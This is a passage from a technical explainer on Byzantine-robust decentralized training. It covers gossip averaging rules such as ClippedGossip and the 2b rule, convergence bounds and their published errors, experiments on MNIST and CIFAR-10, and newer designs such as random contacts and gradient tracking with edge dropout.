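The mean rises until the gradients, which pull it back towards 0, cancel the push. It settles at 0.65, with the nodes between 0.63 and 0.66. The disagreement is then only about 0.0002, and nearly all of the total error of 0.42 is squared drift. Communicating still helps the nodes, because without it each would end at its own value and the total error would be 2.

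Lowering the learning rate does not help. With $h=0.005$ the mean still settles at 0.65, but takes ten times as long. A smaller gradient step creates less disagreement for the attackers to exploit, but it also pulls the mean back more weakly, and the two effects cancel.

### Two numbers connect averaging to training

The example suggests that an analysis of training needs only bounds on how much a round shrinks disagreement and how far it lets the mean move. Farhadkhani and colleagues express these bounds for nearest-neighbour averaging with the numbers $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, and call a step that satisfies such bounds an *$(\alpha,\lambda)$-reduction*. Their convergence proof for training uses nothing else about the averaging rule, so Gaucher and colleagues could reuse it for every robust gossip rule in their 2025 paper. Training has some guarantee whenever $\alpha<1$ and $\lambda$ is finite.

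The requirement is weaker than $r$-robustness. An $(\alpha,\lambda)$-reduction is $r$-robust with $r=\alpha+\lambda$ only if that sum is below 1. If $\lambda$ is 4, applying the rule once may increase the nodes' error, yet training with it still converges to a region around a good model, and the size of that region is what matters.

A short calculation, simpler than the published proofs, shows where the size comes from. Assume that momentum has averaged out the noise and that $h$ is small. A gradient step raises the square root of the disagreement by at most $h\zeta$, and a gossip round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt\alpha$. Before each round it therefore settles at no more than

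$$h\zeta\,(1+\sqrt\alpha+\alpha+\dots)=\frac{h\zeta}{1-\sqrt\alpha}.$$

The attackers can move the mean by $\sqrt\lambda$ times this amount, while the gradient step moves it by $h\|\nabla f\|$. Both movements contain $h$, which cancels. Training is sure to make progress as long as the gradient step is the larger of the two, so it can stall only where

$$\|\nabla f(\bar x)\|^2\le\frac{\lambda}{(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2}\,\zeta^2 .$$

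The learning rate does control the disagreement, which shrinks with $h^2$. He and colleagues and Gaucher and colleagues both prove that the disagreement falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ steps when the learning rate falls with $1/\sqrt T$. In training, a small enough learning rate can therefore make the disagreement as small as desired, but no learning rate removes the drift.

The same formula explains the earlier result for ClippedGossip. With mixing weights that add up to 1, the one-round theorem of He and colleagues gives $\sqrt\alpha=1-\gamma+c\sqrt b$ and $\lambda=c^2b$. If $b$ is small compared with $\gamma^2$, the bound on the squared gradient is then of order

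$$\frac{b\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

Their training theorem guarantees that neighbourhood under the same condition on $b$. Their proof was the first of this kind for general networks and losses that need not be convex, though it relies on the oracle threshold.

### How many rounds to run per gradient step

Gaucher and colleagues give two bounds for training with a robust gossip rule. As the number of steps grows, the average squared gradient approaches, up to constants,

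$$\frac{\zeta^2}{\gamma^2(1-\delta)^2}\ \text{ with one round per step,}\qquad \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\gamma(1-\delta)^2}\ \text{ with many.}$$

The printed corollary has two errors. It defines $\delta$ as $2\rho/\mu_2$, omitting the factor $b$ that appears in the theorem on averaging, which would make the corruption ratio independent of the number of attackers. For many rounds, it also has $1-\delta$ where the bound derived in the appendix has $(1-\delta)^2$. The appendix bound agrees with the value $\lambda=4\delta/(\gamma(1-\delta)^2)$ for repeated averaging, so the square should be there. For the five nodes with $\rho=2$, where $\delta=0.8$, omitting the square makes the bound five times too small.

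The many-round bound is smaller by a factor of $\gamma\delta$, which seems to conflict with what happens in one-off averaging, where extra rounds can raise the total error. The general form of the bound in the appendix is $C\zeta^2$ with

$$C=c_1+\lambda+\lambda c_1,\qquad c_1=\frac{\alpha(1+\alpha)}{(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

The table gives its values for a poorly connected network with $\gamma=\delta=0.1$, where the guaranteed total error of one-off averaging was lowest after about four rounds.

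| Gossip rounds per gradient step | $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 217 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| 17 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 3.86 | 3.9 |
| no limit | 0 | 4.71 | 4.7 |

In one-off averaging, leftover disagreement between nodes affects the result only once. In training, each gradient step adds to the disagreement that is left, so a weak round allows a large standing disagreement to build up, and $c_1$ measures how much this harms training. Moving from one round to 17 lowers $c_1$ from about 215 to 0.4, which easily offsets the increase in $\lambda$. Beyond 17 rounds there is little disagreement left to remove, and $C$ rises again.

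Stopping the averaging early does not prevent drift either, because attackers can exploit the disagreement left over from one training step in the next. This can be made exact for small learning rates. After $k$ rounds, $\sqrt\alpha$ becomes $\alpha^{k/2}$ and $\sqrt\lambda$ grows in proportion to $1-\alpha^{k/2}$, so the ratio $\lambda/(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ is the same for every $k$ (4.71 in the table's example).

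By that reckoning, much of the improvement from 217 to 2.4 comes from the proof, not the algorithm. The one-round bound is large even without attackers. For five honest nodes in a line, it allows a final squared gradient of about 150 times $\zeta^2$, although the analysis of He and colleagues shows that training without attackers reaches any accuracy if it runs long enough. In the five-node training problem, running three rounds per step, enough for full agreement, slightly worsens the resting point, from 0.65 to 0.71.

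Extra rounds also require more communication. The theorem needs about $1/(\gamma(1-\delta))$ rounds per gradient step, times a logarithmic factor, and each round sends a whole model in both directions over every link. For a model with ten million parameters stored in four bytes each, 17 rounds mean sending 680 megabytes to each neighbour per gradient step, instead of 40. The extra rounds also shrink the part of the bound that comes from gradient noise, by a factor of about nine in this example. That part falls with $1/\sqrt T$, so judging only by the bounds, the nodes would need roughly ninety times fewer gradient steps and would send less data in total. A designer should test this before relying on it, since it compares two upper bounds and at least one of them is loose.

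### The error that differing data make unavoidable

Some of the drift would remain under any algorithm. Suppose six fully linked nodes train on the loss $(x-x_i)^2$ with $x_i$ equal to −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all six follow the algorithm exactly, but one is Byzantine and has made up its data. The honest optimum is 0 if the Byzantine node is the one at 3, and 1 if it is the one at −2. The messages are the same in both cases, so an honest node ends with the same model and misses the optimum by 0.5 or more in at least one of them.

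The two cases are mirror images, so a rule that treats up and down alike can do no better than this on the five-node problem. The $2b$ rule's 0.65 is close to that limit. More data or communication does not help, because the false node sends only what an honest node could have sent.

With a central server, the unavoidable part of the squared gradient is proportional to the share of Byzantine nodes times $\zeta^2$, a lower bound that *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* credits to Allouah and colleagues (2023). The bound is zero if $\zeta$ is zero, since an honest node then knows what the other honest gradients should look like. Another exception, which He and colleagues point out, is a model large enough to fit every node's data at once. All the honest gradients are then zero at the same parameters, so they don't differ there. How much harm attackers can do in practice depends on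 how close a real model gets to those parameters during training.

### Robust rules that fail without attackers

A rule that treats unusual models as suspicious can stop honest nodes from learning from one another. He et al. tested this on their dumbbell network, with ten honest nodes in each group and no Byzantine nodes. The nodes trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and both groups drew from the same mix of data.

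When nodes combined models with the geometric median or the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the average model of each group reached over 80 per cent accuracy, but the average of all twenty models was below 30 per cent. Checking only the accuracy inside each group would have missed this failure. The node at the end of the link between the groups receives one model from outside and nine from its own group, so the outside model has almost no effect under a median-like rule. Each group therefore trains its own network from scratch. Two neural networks can do the same task with quite different parameters, and averaging those parameters gives a network that does it badly. Under ClippedGossip, the average of all the models was at least as good as either group's average.

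When the two groups hold different data, the failure also appears within each group. In a second test, one group held only the MNIST handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. The geometric median, the trimmed mean and Mozi, a rule that also checks neighbours' models against local data, all stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, which is what a classifier gets if it has learned only half of the digits. ClippedGossip performed about as well as plain gossip, because the clipped difference still carries some of the other group's information across the link.

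He and colleagues then tried two remedies. *Bucketing* puts the received models into random pairs and averages each pair before applying the robust rule, which makes unusual honest models stand out less. It raised the trimmed mean above 50 per cent but the geometric median by only one point. Adding a random second link between the groups sped up ClippedGossip but left the other three rules at 50 per cent, because they discard the models that arrive over the new link. Only the two remedies together got every rule above 50 per cent.

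ClippedGossip used a constant threshold of 1 in most of the MNIST runs. A constant threshold does harm in the later rounds of one-off averaging. In these runs, however, the learning rate is also constant, so the gradient steps keep the honest models some distance apart and the threshold never becomes large relative to that distance. When He et al. varied the threshold from 0.1 to 10 on a dumbbell with one attacker per group, accuracy hardly changed. This may not hold in long runs with a falling learning rate.

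### Training under attack

He and colleagues also trained on a ring of five honest nodes with two Byzantine neighbours each, then added another attacker beside one node, leaving it with two honest neighbours and three Byzantine ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack before this addition but never after it. ClippedGossip withstood it in both cases, although the ring's $\mu_2$ of about 1.38 is far below the spectral limit. But all five nodes had the same kind of data, so each could have trained a good model alone, and a small clipping threshold of 0.1 kept the attackers from spoiling it. The test shows that the rule protects a node's own training, but not that the nodes learned much from each other.

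He and colleagues tested nodes with different data on a small-world network of ten honest nodes and a torus of nine, with two attackers in each. ClippedGossip was the most accurate under every attack, and the geometric median came second. Both networks are much better connected than the dumbbell. On a dumbbell under the Dissensus attack, accuracy fell as the Byzantine weight grew. At the highest weights, the average of all models was less accurate than the average within either group, as it had been for the median rules without any attacker.

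In their 2025 experiments, Gaucher and colleagues again used the two groups of 13 with $\mu_2=16$. The nodes trained a small image classifier on MNIST for 300 steps, with one gossip round per step and between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours each. The $2b$ rule was highly resilient. Spectral Heterogeneity damaged the three older rules from the averaging runs more than Dissensus or ALIE did. All the rules used momentum, including Iterative Outlier Scissors, whose designers had not used it, so only the averaging differed.

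The ranking of the rules agrees with the theory, but the runs test one part of it only lightly. Each node drew its own random mixture of digits, so the two groups held similar data overall. The averaging experiments had built a gap between the groups into the starting values, but here the attack had to create it. Splitting the data along the weakest links, as in the dumbbell test with separate digits, would make the attack easier, and the 2025 runs don't include that case.

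On CIFAR-10, the network had two groups of eight with six links from each node to the other group, so $\mu_2=12$. The paper's table of settings lists three Byzantine neighbours per node, but the text and captions give one. The conditions for both the $2b$ rule and trimming hold if there is one. With three, trimming would need $\mu_2>24$, and the $2b$ rule has a guarantee only with the sharper constant $\rho=2-1/b$. For MNIST on random networks, the table likewise lists three Byzantine neighbours but the text gives four.

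Each training experiment in this paper used only one random seed, so small gaps between curves may be due to chance. Gaucher and colleagues also report that on CIFAR-10 the training loss did not always predict test accuracy, particularly under the Spectral Heterogeneity and Dissensus attacks. An attack can noticeably raise the loss while barely changing test accuracy.

### Newer designs and the part of the error they reduce

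Several recent methods lower $\lambda$ by limiting what an attacker can do in one round. Under Remove-Then-Clip, an attacker has to stay close to the receiver to have any influence, and that influence is then clipped. Adaptive Robust Clipping (Allouah et al., 2025) is a server method that uses the same threshold as the $2b$ rule. Everyone receives the same model, so there is no disagreement to remove and the whole error is bias. Neither method changes $\zeta$ or the network's connectivity.

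Random contacts, the method of *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, go after connectivity. If no node ever draws more than $\hat b$ Byzantine peers among the $s$ it asks in a round, the final squared gradient is of order

$$\frac{\hat b+1}{s+1}\,\zeta^2 ,$$

with no factor of $\gamma$, because a random sample represents the whole network and not one corner of it. The 1 in the numerator comes from sampling. Different nodes hear from different peers, so their models differ after a round even if all the peers are honest.

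The guarantee requires a more accurate averaging rule than the experiments used. Let $\kappa$ be the rule's squared error divided by the variance of the honest models it receives. The theorem requires $\alpha<1$, and hence $\kappa<1/6$. No rule can achieve this unless fewer than an eighth of the $s+1$ models are false. Suppose $\hat b$ of the models equal 1 and the rest equal 0. If all the models equal to 1 are false, the honest models agree and the rule must return 0. If $\hat b$ of the models equal to 0 are false instead, the rule receives the same inputs and still returns 0, so $\kappa\ge\hat b/(s+1-2\hat b)$.

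The MNIST runs allowed for six or seven false models among 16, and the CIFAR-10 runs for three among seven, all far more than an eighth. Under three attacks, the method still reached very high accuracy on MNIST and nearly 75 per cent on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, querying six of the 19 other nodes worked as well as querying all of them. These results are good evidence that the method works against these attacks, but the theorem does not explain them.

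The same paper compares the method with the $2b$ rule, trimming and ClippedGossip on fixed random networks that carry the same traffic. Random sampling was more accurate on MNIST, most clearly when each node had few contacts, and its worst-off node did consistently better. But the comparison puts the fixed networks at a disadvantage, because their rules also had to allow for $\hat b$ Byzantine neighbours, where $\hat b$ is the largest number any node meets in any round of the run. With 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, and 15 contacts each, $\hat b$ is 7 over 200 rounds, so the $2b$ rule would clip 14 of about 15 messages. On a network that never changes, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours would usually be four or five. The paper also notes that a fixed network may be the only one available if most pairs of nodes cannot reach each other.

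*Gradient tracking* addresses heterogeneity directly. Each node keeps a second vector $y_i$, its estimate of the average gradient of the whole network, and updates its model with $y_i$ instead of its own gradient. In every round it averages $y_i$ with its neighbours' estimates and adds the change in its own gradient since the last round. If all nodes are honest, the mean of the estimates always equals the mean of the current gradients, and differences between local gradients no longer drive the models apart at the optimum. The method doubles communication because each node sends both a model and an estimate in every round.

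*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* adds two defences. Nodes clip the models and estimates they receive at a shared, constant threshold $\tau$, so that the errors from clipping between honest nodes cancel in their mean. They also randomly skip links to neighbours whose models or estimates look unusual. If they skipped every Byzantine link, the models would converge to a region that depends on gradient noise but not on how much the nodes' data differ. This does not contradict the lower bound for made-up data, because nodes that can skip exactly the Byzantine links already know which nodes are Byzantine. The skipping rule cannot skip every Byzantine link all the time, because its suspicion score is capped, which leaves every link a positive chance of use.

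Tracking makes any Byzantine messages that get through more dangerous. The error they add to the estimates' mean is permanent, so errors of up to $b\tau$ per round can accumulate without limit. To prevent this, the paper adds a leak, in which each node discards a fraction $\beta_{\text{leak}}$ of its old estimate every round. This caps the accumulated error at $b\tau(1-\beta_{\text{leak}})/\beta_{\text{leak}}$, which is nine times the per-round maximum when $\beta_{\text{leak}} = 0.1$. A larger leak removes the effects of attacks sooner but makes the estimate more like the node's own gradient, which brings back part of the error caused by differences between the nodes' data.

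With a constant threshold $\tau$, a smaller learning rate lets attackers hold the models farther from the optimum. The theory assumes that the average loss is strongly convex, meaning that the gradient pulls the model back with a force of at least $\mu$ times its distance from the optimum. Attackers can push the mean of the models by $b\tau$ in a round, while a gradient step pulls it back by about $h\mu$ times that distance. The two balance at a distance of $b\tau/(h\mu)$, so halving the learning rate $h$ doubles the distance. The steady-state bound contains the square of this distance. In the five-node problem, the learning rate made no difference because the $2b$ rule's thresholds shrink along with the gradient steps.

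On MNIST, the leaky version was more accurate than the coordinate-wise trimmed mean under sign-flipping, ALIE and an attack that reverses the average gradient. The largest gain, 4.3 percentage points, came under the stealthier attacks. Training still converged when the attackers' messages looked normal enough to avoid being skipped, so in those runs the protection came from the clipping and the leak.
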